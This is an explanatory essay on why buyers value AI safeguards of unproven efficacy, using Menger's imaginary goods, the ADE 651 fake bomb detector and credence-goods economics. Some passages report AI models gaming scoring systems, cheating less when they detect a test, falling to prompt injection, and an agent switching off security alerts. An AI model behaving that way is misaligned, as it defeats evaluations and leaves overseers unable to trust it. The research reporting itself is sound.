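# How people come to value AI safety measures whose efficacy is unverified

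## What an unverified safety measure is and what it means to value one

An AI safety measure, or safeguard, is anything people add to an AI system, or to the way they use it, to reduce harm. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its replies, testing it before release, requiring a person to approve its actions, and showing a warning on the screen. Companies, public bodies and private users choose such measures, pay for them and depend on them, often before anyone has shown that they work.

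An imaginary travel insurer wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions and has two offers at the same price. Only one of the makers has published an account of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is an account of this kind. It describes how the company trains models to behave as intended, confines them to closed environments during research, blocks some uses and monitors the rest. The insurer's staff hold 200 trial conversations with the chatbot whose maker published the account, see nothing alarming and sign the contract. A month later they stop reading the transcripts. The insurer has plainly placed some value on safeguards, but nothing it has done so far would establish whether it has gained any protection.

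Products that claim to have safeguards can differ greatly in how well they are protected. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the start-up Gray Swan's tests of how well models withstand indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to steer a system through disguised instructions. Across 15 attacks, the probability of compromise was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The maker's name doesn't reliably indicate how safe a model is either. Another measure tracked how often models game a scoring system instead of doing the task, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate that UA.News lists, at 62.8%.

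### Efficacy and the three states of evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 100 experts survey the research, defines a safeguard as a protective measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". Under this definition, a filter meant to prevent harm is a safeguard even if it catches nothing.

Efficacy is how much a safeguard reduces the harm it is there to reduce, under the conditions in which people use it. One simple way to write it is

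E = 1 − H₁/H₀

where H₁ is the rate of harm with the safeguard and H₀ the rate without it, in otherwise equal conditions. If a chatbot would give 40 harmful replies in every 100,000 without a filter and gives 10 with it, the filter's efficacy is 75%. The insurer can at best observe H₁. It never runs the chatbot without its safeguards, so H₀ is a guess. A quiet year is what the insurer would see if the filter were excellent, and also what it would see if its customers never asked for anything dangerous.

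The conditions of a test matter as much as the ratio it produces. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. A figure that testers obtained in English may not hold for a customer who writes in Yoruba.

A safeguard is unverified for a particular harm and set of conditions when nobody has adequate evidence about whether it reduces that harm by a useful amount. This is different from a safeguard that adequate tests have shown to fail. How much evidence is adequate depends on the stakes. A few dozen trials without a failure might be enough for a filter on swear words, but would be far too few for one meant to stop help with weapons.

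"Unverified" describes what people know about a safeguard, so an excellent safeguard can still be unverified. A buyer who dismisses an unverified safeguard as useless goes as far beyond the evidence as one who calls it proven. The evidence for a safeguard can differ by purpose. Watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI-generated text, images or sound, help researchers to trace such material, according to Bengio and colleagues, but people can forge or remove them. So there is some evidence that watermarks help with tracing, and evidence that they don't stop a determined forger. Test results can also go out of date, because once the maker replaces the underlying model, they describe a product that the insurer no longer uses.

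### Four signs of valuing a safeguard

A person can show that she values a safeguard by saying that it matters to her, by giving up money, time or convenience for it, or by choosing a product that has it over one that lacks it. She can also act as if it works, by dropping precautions she would otherwise have kept. The insurer chose an offer because of its safeguards and, once its staff stopped reading transcripts, acted as if those safeguards worked. It paid nothing extra for them, since the two offers cost the same.

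People can show one of these signs without the others because different pressures affect each one. Someone who tells a survey that safety is "very important" gives up nothing by saying so. Payment is stronger evidence, but a bank may buy a filter because its regulator expects one, keep every human reviewer it had before, and think little of the filter. If every chatbot on the market has the same filter, choosing a chatbot doesn't show whether the buyer cares about the filter. People can also rely on a measure without meaning to. A user who has never heard of the filter, and would not pay for it, may still stop checking the chatbot's medical advice because nothing has gone wrong yet. In an organisation, the signs may come from different people, since one department may write the safety requirement, another pay the bill and a third decide how closely to watch the system.

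A survey of stated concern does not establish what people would pay for a safeguard, and neither stated concern nor willingness to pay shows how they behave once it is in place. Of the four signs, acting as if the safeguard works bears most directly on harm. If the safeguard does nothing, praising it does little harm and paying for it wastes some money, but a person who has given up another precaution is now less safe than before.

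Valuing a safeguard is also different from trusting it, which means expecting it to work and being ready to depend on it. A ferry passenger may value the old life jacket under her seat enough to object if the crew took it away, even though she doubts it would keep her afloat. Conversely, an office worker may trust the company's chatbot to screen out dangerous advice, but value the screening so little that he would switch to an unscreened chatbot that answers faster. People can also value a safeguard for reasons that have little to do with efficacy, for instance because it will look like diligence if something goes wrong. Valuing a safeguard doesn't mean that it does people any good. If people value it for a protective power it lacks, it is an example of what the economist Carl Menger called an imaginary good.

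### Why efficacy is hard to verify

Serious failures of AI systems are rare relative to the number of times people use them, and small tests say little about rare events. Suppose that a chatbot fails with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

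(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call it the rule of three. After ten trials without a failure, the exact bound is 26% (the approximation gives 30%). After the insurer's 200, it is about 1.5%. If the chatbot holds 40,000 conversations a month, the trial's result is consistent with about 600 of them being harmful. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure, and someone would have to be able to recognise a failure in each.

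Even that would bound only H₁, the rate of harm with the safeguard in place. Estimating efficacy requires a second set of trials without the safeguard, and if harm is also rare in those, both sets must be large. Tests can also miss harms that nobody thought to look for. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, switched off security alerts because it had read a user's instruction too broadly. Bengio and colleagues warn against inferring low risk from a search that found nothing, since red teams (groups that look for weaknesses by acting as adversaries) often miss faults, especially when the teams have little access or few resources.

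The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the use, but attackers search for requests that work instead of drawing them at random, and they search again after the developer has repaired the last weakness. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to withstand them, but they need specific examples of failure to train on, so new attacks keep succeeding. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 7% chance of success on each would produce that figure. A tester who made one attempt would then have a 93% chance of seeing the safeguard hold, even though an attacker who made ten would get past it about half the time.

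Models and safeguards also change faster than researchers can evaluate them. According to the November update, this is one reason evidence from realistic conditions is so thin. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. Fixed tests in particular can become outdated, according to Infobae's report on the document, because an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be recognisably artificial to the next.

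A model that detects a test may behave differently in it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A natural worry is that models behave better when they detect a test, and there is a little evidence that they do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and in 7% with it, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The writer spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

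Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' written reasoning suggests that misreading the test's aim contributed to this. The success rate was 61.3% when models identified the aim correctly, and 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming a correct or an incorrect objective moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. The tests and real cases matched only approximately, and six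 models is a small sample. Still, the two studies together give a buyer good reason not to assume that a test score errs in a particular direction.

### How good the evidence is now

Bengio and colleagues list 17 technical safeguards in the 2026 report, and give each of them both a benefit and a limitation. Six of the better-known ones are these:

| Safeguard | Benefit | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
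| Content filters on requests and replies | Very effective against accidental harm and misuse | Need extra computing power; some attacks get through |
| Adversarial training | Makes models resist attempts at misuse | Weaknesses persist |
| Monitors of a model's written reasoning | Help to spot flaws in how the model reasons | Can be unreliable |
| A person who oversees decisions | Essential in some safety-critical uses | People over-trust automated systems and cannot always decide fast enough |
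| Sandboxing, which keeps an agent from acting directly on the outside world | Limits the harm an agent can do | Prevents some useful tasks |
| Watermarks and similar data | Make AI-generated content easier to detect | People can forge or remove them |

There is evidence that most of these safeguards have some effect, and the success rate of attacks has been falling, but evidence of how much they reduce harm in ordinary use is largely missing. In mature safety-critical industries, a system must often meet a numerical threshold of reliability. The 2026 report concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Good test results do not provide that assurance for real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave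 clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Safety measures remain unverified partly because few people are collecting the necessary data. There is little systematic reporting of incidents, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. The November update describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their own risk management, which found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world results. Meanwhile, developers are adopting safeguards before proving that they work. They use adversarial training on almost all of the most advanced models despite its known weaknesses, and many now combine several safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth.

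Later sources add measurements but do not close the gap. The Gray Swan figures are an advance because they come from outside the companies that make the models, but they compare whole models, so a buyer cannot use them to determine what any single safeguard contributes. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary assessment of AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that at the release the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel added that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use.

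## What makes a thing a good, and safeguards valued for powers they lack

Buyers who cannot wait for conclusive evidence have to act on their beliefs about a safeguard, and those beliefs may be false. Menger's idea of an imaginary good describes this kind of error. He introduced it in the first chapter of his *Principles of Economics* (1871), which explains what makes a thing a good.

### Menger's four conditions

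Menger calls a thing useful if it can help to cause the satisfaction of a human need. A useful thing becomes a good only when people recognise that causal connection and have the power to use it. This gives four conditions, which must all hold at once:

1. Need: there is "a human need".
2. Properties: the thing has properties that can bring it into a causal connection with the satisfaction of that need.
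3. Knowledge: there is "human knowledge of this causal connection".
4. Command: people have "command of the thing sufficient to direct it to the satisfaction of the need".

A forest plant that cures fever is useful before anyone discovers the cure, but on this definition it is not yet a good. A thing also stops being a good as soon as one of the conditions fails. If a disease dies out, the medicine for it is no longer a good, even though its chemistry has not changed. For Menger, being a good is therefore a relation between a thing and the people who need it, not "a property inherent in the goods themselves".

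People sometimes treat a thing as a good when it has no causal connection with any need. Menger calls such things imaginary goods, related to needs "only in the opinions of people", and describes two kinds. In the first, people credit a thing with properties it lacks, as with charms, love potions, divining rods and most cosmetics. In the second, they suppose a need that does not exist, as when they buy medicine for an imaginary disease. Menger also includes objects for the worship of idols and instruments of torture in the second kind, which is more contentious. He expected imaginary goods to become fewer as knowledge grew.

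Menger spent the last twenty years of his life revising the book, and the second edition appeared in 1923, after his death. According to its editor, Menger was dissatisfied with his definition of a need, as Becchio reports in *Social Needs, Social Goods, and Human Associations*, a study based on Menger's papers. In the second edition, the first condition became "the perception or the anticipation of a human need", in Becchio's translation.

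Anticipation suits safeguards well, because they are meant to prevent future harm. Perception is more troublesome because people can perceive a danger that isn't there, and a filter against that danger would then seem to meet a condition that it failed in the 1871 edition. But Menger still held that people can be wrong about their needs. The 1923 edition distinguishes real wants from imaginary ones, which come from "defective knowledge" of a person's own nature and place in society. It also attributes needs to associations such as a state or a municipality, which can have purposes of their own. Most buyers of AI filters are organisations, and what an organisation needs from a filter may differ from what its customers need.

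### The conditions applied to a content filter

A filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous replies meets a need if the chatbot would otherwise give replies that hurt someone. The need has to belong to someone in particular. A travel insurer whose customers nearly all ask about lost luggage has little need for a filter that blocks instructions for making explosives, but the public may still need it if one customer in a million asks for such instructions and would use them.

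The filter has the right properties if it stops harmful replies. Efficacy comes in degrees, but any causal connection, however weak, satisfies Menger's condition. A filter that prevents 1% of the harm is therefore a true good, though perhaps a poor one, and only a filter that prevents nothing is an imaginary good in the strict sense. Many disappointing safeguards will prevent some harm, and the buyer's error is then to overestimate how much.

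Whether people know of the causal connection is harder to settle because Menger doesn't say how much evidence knowledge requires. If a confident hunch is enough, a working filter becomes a good as soon as its buyer believes it works. If knowledge requires adequate evidence, no unverified filter is a good yet, and one that works is like the fever plant, useful although nobody has established the connection.

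Command means that the insurer can apply the filter to its own conversations. If the filter runs on the maker's computers, the insurer may have less command than it thinks, because the maker can weaken the filter or switch it off without the insurer's consent. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download loses command of a built-in filter once users can remove it.

An unverified filter is not necessarily an imaginary good, since it may have the required properties. Suppose an insurer runs two filters, each with a record of 200 uneventful trial conversations. One prevents most harm and the other prevents none. The insurer has one useful thing and one imaginary good, but cannot tell which is which. If a later test shows that the second filter doesn't work, that filter was already an imaginary good when the insurer bought it.

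### How much of a filter's value is imagined

In a later chapter, Menger says that a good's value depends on the importance of the satisfactions for which people are "conscious of being dependent" on it. A mistaken belief about that dependence therefore produces a mistaken value, and the size of the mistake can be worked out.

Suppose that a firm expects to lose $100,000 a year through harmful replies from its chatbot, and believes that a filter would prevent 80% of this loss. It values the filter at $80,000 a year. If the filter in fact prevents 10%, it is worth $10,000, and the other $70,000 is imagined. In general,

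value to the firm = bL

imagined part = (b − E)L

where L is the expected loss without the filter, b is the efficacy that the firm believes in and E is the real efficacy. If the filter costs $30,000 a year, the firm thinks that it gains $50,000 from the purchase, when it actually loses $20,000.

The firm can also undervalue the filter. If it believes the filter prevents 10% when it really prevents 80%, the firm overlooks $70,000 of value and will refuse to pay $30,000 for something worth $80,000.

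The firm may also be wrong about L. If the filter does prevent 80% of the loss but the true expected loss is only $5,000, the filter is worth $4,000, and the remaining $76,000 of the firm's valuation comes from exaggerating the danger. This is a milder version of Menger's medicine for a disease that does not exist. Testing the filter would not reveal the mistake, because the filter works as well as the firm believes.

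So far the firm has been sure of itself. A more careful firm might think that there is an even chance that the filter prevents 80% of the loss and an even chance that it prevents nothing. Its expected value is then

0.5 × $80,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $40,000

The filter is worth either $80,000 to the firm or nothing. If the firm cares only about the average outcome and has judged the chances well, it should pay at most $40,000. Paying that much would be reasonable even if the filter turned out to be useless, just as it is reasonable for a farmer to insure against hail even if none falls.

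A second firm with the same evidence might value the filter at $80,000. That is $40,000 more than its evidence supports, even if the filter turns out to work. Whether a valuation fits the evidence is therefore a separate question from whether it fits the facts. The even chance needs support too, because a firm that picked it for lack of any idea whether the filter works is still guessing, only now about the probability instead of the efficacy.

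### Can a valuation be mistaken?

Many economists would object to calling any part of a valuation imaginary. Ludwig von Mises, a later member of Menger's Austrian school, did so in *Epistemological Problems of Economics*. He argued that economics has to explain the prices people actually pay, not the prices they would pay if they met some critic's standard of rationality. Fashions change the price of clothes, for example, and no one can explain those prices without reference to "fanciful wishes". People also pay for cosmetics and idols, so economists have to explain those prices in the same way.

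Mises therefore thought it "pointless" to separate real goods from imaginary ones. He proposed replacing the conditions about properties and knowledge with a single condition, that people believe the thing can satisfy their wants. On that definition, the filter is a good as soon as the firm believes it works, and it is worth $80,000 to the firm whether or not it does. Some introductions still present Menger's view this way. One from the Mises Institute concludes that our judgment, or rather our opinion, makes a thing a good.

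Mises argued that Menger had failed to keep to his own principle. As evidence he quoted a passage from Menger's preface that lists the questions of economics, such as whether a thing is useful "to me" or has value "to me". Mises's quotation stops before the end of the sentence, where Menger says that all these matters are "fully as independent of my will as any law of chemistry". In Menger's view, usefulness varies from person to person because people have different needs, but it does not depend on what they wish or decide. Whether a medicine helps me depends on my illness, and I can be wrong about that. The foreword to Mises's book traces the disagreement to the nature of wants, which Menger saw as almost physiological facts and Mises replaced with preferences.

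Mises is right about prices. To predict what the firm will offer for the filter, an economist needs to know b, and E matters only once it changes what the firm believes. His objection also works well against some of Menger's examples of imagined needs. Economics cannot show that a worshipper who wants a statue is mistaken, and an instrument of torture does what the torturer wants.

A false causal belief differs from an odd taste. Someone who wears a perfume because she likes the smell can hardly be mistaken about liking it, but if she wears it because she thinks it keeps malaria mosquitoes away, she can be badly mistaken by her own standard, since she wants to avoid malaria. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the buyer would still want the thing if she knew what it did. Mises himself fitted preferences into a logic of means and ends, as the foreword points out, and a person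 can choose a means that does not lead to her end.

Safeguards are nearly always a means to an end. The firm wants smaller losses, so a filter that prevents only a tenth of them falls far short by the firm's own standard. Some buyers would keep such a filter even after learning how little it prevents, perhaps because it reassures customers or satisfies an auditor. They are paying for that benefit, which the filter may really provide. But for everyone exposed to the chatbot, the remaining harm is still (1 − E)L, or $90,000 a year in the example, whatever the firm thinks of the filter.

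### The ADE 651 bomb detector

Menger's list of imaginary goods included divining rods, and more than a century later the British businessman James McCormick sold them to governments as bomb detectors. His ADE 651 was a hand-held wand with an antenna on a swivel. According to the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, it had no battery and supposedly ran on the user's static electricity. The seller claimed that it could detect explosives, drugs and banknotes, even from kilometres away. For an earlier model, McCormick bought 300 novelty golf-ball finders, which retailed for less than $20, and relabelled them, according to court reports that the legal blog View from LL2 quotes in *R v McCormick*.

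The most reliable figures come from the sentencing judge, Hone (2013), who wrote in *R -v- James McCormick* that McCormick sold over 7,000 devices at prices between $2,500 and $30,000. Each cost less than $50 to make, so even the cheapest sold for at least fifty times its cost. One invoice showed sales of more than $38 million to Iraq over nearly three years, and McCormick admitted to total sales of more than $50 million. The Los Angeles Times, in *British man gets 10 years in jail for selling fake bomb detectors* (2013), gave a higher estimate of $77.8 million and named Belgium, Niger and Saudi Arabia among the buyers. The newspaper Dawn adds Afghanistan, Syria and Lebanon. A 2009 column in the Mail & Guardian also gave a higher price than the judge did, reporting that Iraq's interior ministry bought 800 devices for $32 million, or $40,000 each.

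The columnist looked for independent tests of the ADE 651 and found none. Researchers had repeatedly tested similar devices, which did no better than chance. In an informal trial, two people working for the New York Times took licensed rifles and ammunition through nine Iraqi police checkpoints that used the ADE 651, and none of the checkpoints found the weapons. DefenceTalk reported in *Iraq explosives detection gadget does not work* that bombers brought almost two tonnes of explosives into the centre of Baghdad in October 2009 and killed 153 people. An American general who helped train the Iraqi forces said he had no confidence in the device.

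Major General Jehad al-Jabiri of the interior ministry defended the detector: "Whether it's magic or scientific, what I care about is it detects bombs." This is a sound standard for buying a detector. Menger's conditions require only that a thing works and that people know it does, not that anyone understands how. If the general was sincere, his mistake was to think he knew that the detector worked.

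In April 2013 a London jury convicted McCormick of three counts of fraud, and Hone gave him ten years in prison, the maximum. The judge found that the wand detected explosives "no better than random chance". He accepted that nobody could prove it had caused a particular death, and that Iraqi checkpoints also used other detection devices. But he concluded that the wand had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries by giving people a false sense of security.

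There is some evidence of how this could have happened. According to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Doghouse*, checkpoints normally used the wand instead of physically inspecting vehicles, and physical inspections find at least some bombs. The same thing can happen with a filter. Suppose the firm in the earlier example dismissed reviewers who prevented $20,000 of losses a year because it trusted a filter that prevents $10,000. The firm would be $10,000 a year worse off, even before counting the cost of the filter.

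Hone found that soldiers believed in the ADE 651, so for them it was an imaginary good. The people who signed the contracts may have seen it differently. View from LL2 quotes an American inspector's report in which an Iraqi counterpart says that 75% of the contract's value went to kickbacks for officials. The blog infers that most of the officials who arranged such purchases knew the devices were useless. If so, the device met all four of Menger's conditions for them. They wanted money, the gap between price and cost provided it, they understood the connection, and they controlled the purchase. When someone told McCormick that the detectors didn't work, he answered "yes they do, they make lots of money," according to a former employee's recollection in The Independent.

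Bribery also makes prices a poor guide to belief. The GT200, a similar device from another British seller, cost up to $48,000 in Thailand, where View from LL2 describes widespread irregularities in the purchases. Buyers whom the seller had apparently deceived rather than bribed, including a United Nations programme, paid as little as $5,000. Inferring b from the price would suggest that the Thai agencies had the most faith in the device, when they may have had the least.

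### Bulletproofing magic in eastern Congo

People can value a useless safeguard even when no seller has a criminal motive. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra (2017), in *Why Being Wrong Can Be Right*, studied spells used in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo that are supposed to protect fighters from bullets. Their main example, from interviews in 2015, is the village of Bulambika. A Hutu militia had raided the area for years, and in May 2012 it killed 32 people in a neighbouring village.

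That year an elder dreamed that his ancestors had taught him to make young men bulletproof. He travelled to a distant forest for roots, plants and animal organs and made a powder from them. He gave the powder to a goat and asked other villagers to shoot the animal. The goat survived, and the villagers took this as proof. Young men who would earlier have fled now went through the ritual, stayed and fought, at first with machetes and later also with guns they took from the dead. Some were shot and died. By March 2015 the village had been at peace for two years.

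The belief is common in the region. Of 53 active armed groups for which Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra had information, 46 used military spells. The spells come in 46 variants, some meant to make fighters invisible or stop helicopters in the air.

### Why belief in useless safeguards lasts

People died when the wand and the powder failed, but others kept believing in both, partly because informative tests were so rare. As NZ Skeptics noted in *For sale* (2013), very few bombs pass through a checkpoint, however many people the guards search. If one car in 100,000 carries a bomb and a checkpoint sees 1,000 cars a day, a bomb will pass through about once every hundred days. A wand that never reacts will be right about 99,999 cars out of 100,000. When it is wrong, the bomb goes off somewhere else, and the guard who waved the car through may never find out. Similarly, a filter that blocks nothing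 is right about nearly every conversation with an ordinary chatbot.

When someone does carry out a test, it may be too weak to justify the confidence that follows. The goat in Bulambika is a good example. Suppose that a villager thought beforehand that there was one chance in ten that the powder worked. Suppose also that a working powder would certainly save the goat, and that the marksmen would miss an unprotected goat half the time. After the goat's survival, the probability that the powder works should be

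0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

The test gave some evidence that the powder worked, but the villager should still have thought it probably didn't. Ten goats surviving in a row would have been much stronger evidence, because without protection that would happen only about once in a thousand attempts.

Confident buyers also have little reason to ask for a test, so those with the most inflated beliefs are the least likely to look for evidence that would correct them. Suppose again that the filter costs $30,000 a year. The careful firm, which gives it an even chance of working, expects to gain $10,000 if it buys at once. With a reliable test, it would buy only if the filter worked and would expect to gain half of $50,000, or $25,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $15,000 for the test. A firm that is certain of the 80% figure would pay nothing, because it is sure that no result would change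 its mind.

Believers can also explain failures away. In Iraq, police who found nothing in a car the wand had pointed at might blame perfume, air freshener or the driver's gold fillings. Defenders of the GT200 in Thailand said that the operator had been tired or ill, according to an American embassy cable quoted in View from LL2. The Congolese spells protect a fighter only for hours or days, and only if he obeys conditions such as not drinking rainwater or eating cucumbers. If he is shot, believers can conclude that he broke a condition. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra point out that his death is equally consistent with the belief being false, and that his comrades can seldom check what he ate.

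Such explanations are sometimes correct. A working detector can fail because its operator is exhausted, and a good filter can fail because a customer has set it up wrongly. The test is whether anyone could have applied the explanation before the result was known. If the seller states the required conditions in advance and an observer records whether each trial meets them, a failure under those conditions counts against the product. But people who look for a broken condition only after a failure will usually find one, so even repeated failures will not count against the product.

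An upgrade can have a similar effect. The Congolese spell known as *arrête-canon* used hand movements to stop bullets from leaving a gun. Machine guns fired too fast for that, so the elders developed a new spell for bullets of any speed. Users of the old spell could conclude that it was out of date rather than that it had never worked. Makers of AI safeguards often have good reasons to release new versions, but every new version also gives customers a reason to disregard the failures of the last one.

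Another reason is that the people who choose a safeguard may not be the people it is supposed to protect. The officials who bought the ADE 651 did not have to stand at the checkpoints, and when an inquiry into the purchase began, the ministry stopped it under a law that lets a minister halt investigations of his own staff. The bomb squad in the Thai province of Yala told American diplomats that they had never believed in the GT200, but that their superiors had ordered them to use it. Thai activists worried about civilians whom the security forces had detained solely because of its readings. A company that buys a chatbot filter is in a somewhat similar position to the officials if harmful replies mostly hurt its customers or strangers.

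For these reasons, some people can know for years that a safeguard is useless without that knowledge reaching those who could act on it. A whistleblower spoke up about McCormick in 2008, and The Bulletin's *Iraqis' bomb detectors seen as all but useless* (2009) reported that by November 2009 a retired American officer was comparing the wand to a Ouija board. Yet UPI's *Iraq* (2013) describes security forces in Iraq and Lebanon still using it days after the judge had sent its seller to prison. Menger expected imaginary goods to dwindle as knowledge advanced, but he did not account for this delay or for the people who profit from it.

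### When a false belief helps the group

Unlike the Iraqi officials, the villagers of Bulambika who held the belief faced the bullets themselves. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra suggest why the belief could survive anyway. Defending a village takes joint effort, and each villager bears all the risk of his own fighting while others share the benefit. Villagers who see the risks correctly will therefore fight less than would be best for all of them. A belief that makes fighting seem safer can correct this.

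Their model has two villagers, who choose efforts e₁ and e₂ between 0 and 1. Together they produce an amount of security √(e₁e₂), so that each one's effort achieves more if the other also fights. The true cost of effort to each villager is e²/2, but a believer perceives it as only γe²/2, where γ is less than 1. The first villager chooses e₁ to maximise

√(e₁e₂) − γe₁²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives ½√(e₂/e₁) = γe₁. If both villagers hold the same belief, they choose the same effort, and the equation reduces to e = 1/(2γ). Their true payoffs, which include the full cost of fighting, are then as follows:

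| Share of the cost that both perceive (γ) | Effort of each | True payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no false belief) | 1/2 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

Two villagers who underestimate the cost by half end up better off than two who see it correctly, but only if both hold the false belief. If only one does (γ = 1/2), the same equations give an effort of about 0.84 for the believer and 0.59 for the sceptic. The believer's payoff falls to 0.35, less than if neither believed, while the sceptic's rises to 0.53. The belief can also be too strong. If effort could go above 1, villagers who perceived only a third of the cost would each choose 1.5, and their payoffs would drop back to 0.375.

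Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra suggest that villages with the belief survive more often and that other villages copy them. The argument is coherent, but the evidence is thin. Bulambika is a single case, and its fighters acquired guns as well as confidence. Spells are common, used by 46 of the 53 groups, but this doesn't show that they helped the groups survive. All seven groups without spells had Rwandan origins or ties, so shared culture may explain much of the pattern.

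The spells may help villages in another way, because many of their conditions forbid fighters to steal from, rape or kill civilians. A fighter who thinks he would lose his protection if he stole has a strong reason not to steal.

In Menger's terms, the powder is an imaginary good if the need is to survive being shot. It does help meet the village's need for defenders, because it gives fighters courage, but the villagers do not know of this causal connection. The powder is therefore useful for that need without being a good in Menger's sense. It is unlikely to become one, because a fighter who understood that the powder only made him braver would probably lose his courage.

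Whether a useless AI safeguard could benefit a group in this way depends on what people do with their false confidence. In Bulambika, it led people to do more of something they had been doing too little of. But at the Iraqi checkpoints the police searched fewer cars by hand, and the insurer's staff stopped reading transcripts. The conditions attached to the spells are a more promising parallel. A filter that blocks nothing might still reduce harm if its contract required the firm to record and investigate every complaint. The benefit would then come from the investigations, which the firm could do without buying the filter.

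## Safety as a quality that buyers cannot check

Anyone who doubted the ADE 651 could have tested it in an afternoon by hiding explosives in a few of twenty parked cars, but a firm that doubts its chatbot's filter has no test that easy. Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them, because this timing affects what sellers can profit from making.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

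In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated qualities that shoppers can judge before they buy from those they can judge only by using the product. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of tinned tuna is an experience quality. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after use unless they pay for expert knowledge. One of their examples was an appendix operation. The patient recovers in the same way whether the surgeon removed a diseased appendix or a healthy one, so he cannot tell from his recovery whether he needed the operation. A credence good is one whose most important qualities are credence qualities.

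Buyers can check some parts of a chatbot's safety before signing up and others only by using it, and there are some they may never be able to check. Before signing up, a parent can see that the chatbot has parental controls and that its maker has published a safety policy, but not whether either works. After a week of use, she also knows how often it refuses harmless requests. She will probably never learn how well it resists a determined attacker, whether the maker's staff read her son's conversations, or whether its advice about a rare illness was right.

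Rare failures belong with the credence qualities even when they are obvious once they happen. Suppose that one chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 100,000 and another in one out of 10,000. A user who has 1,000 conversations a year has a 99% chance of a clean year with the safer chatbot and a 90% chance with the other. If she began by thinking it equally likely that she had either one, a clean year should raise her confidence that she has the safer one from 50% to

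0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

She has learned almost nothing, although one product is ten times as dangerous as the other.

Some buyers can check a quality more easily than others. A bank with its own security testers can measure how well a chatbot resists common attacks before signing the contract, so this resistance is close to a search quality for the bank but a credence quality for a corner shop without such staff. If a chatbot's replies help someone harm a stranger, the buyer may never hear of it, even if she monitors her own conversations carefully.

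Some experimental evidence supports treating AI advice as a credence good. According to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) found that people struggled to verify the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using them. Explanations could make the problem worse.

Users often find it easier to notice the harmless requests a filter blocks than the attacks it stops. A maker who loosens the filter therefore pleases customers at once, and they cannot see what protection they have lost. Some loosening may be an improvement, since filters can be too strict, but the maker could not tell from sales figures alone when to stop.

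### The lemons mechanism

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for a bad used car, describes what can happen to a market when sellers know more than buyers. The argument applies directly to AI products.

Suppose that two makers sell chatbots to small businesses. The careful maker's product is worth $100 a month to a customer and costs $75 to provide. The careless maker's product looks the same, but expected losses from harmful replies reduce its worth to $40, and it costs $20 to provide. Customers cannot tell the two apart, so both sell at one price. If half the products on offer are careful ones, a customer who knows this will pay at most

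0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $40 = $70

At that price the careful maker loses $5 a month on every customer and stops selling. Only the careless product remains, and once customers realise this they pay no more than $40. A customer and the careful maker could have shared a gain of $25 a month, but they no longer trade.

With many grades of quality, the process can repeat. Each fall in price drives out the best remaining sellers, which lowers the average quality and so the price. The process can also stop early. If 60% of the chatbots on offer were careful ones, customers would pay up to $76 and the careful maker would stay, with a profit of $1. But the maker could raise its profit to $56 by copying its rival, because customers would not notice the difference.

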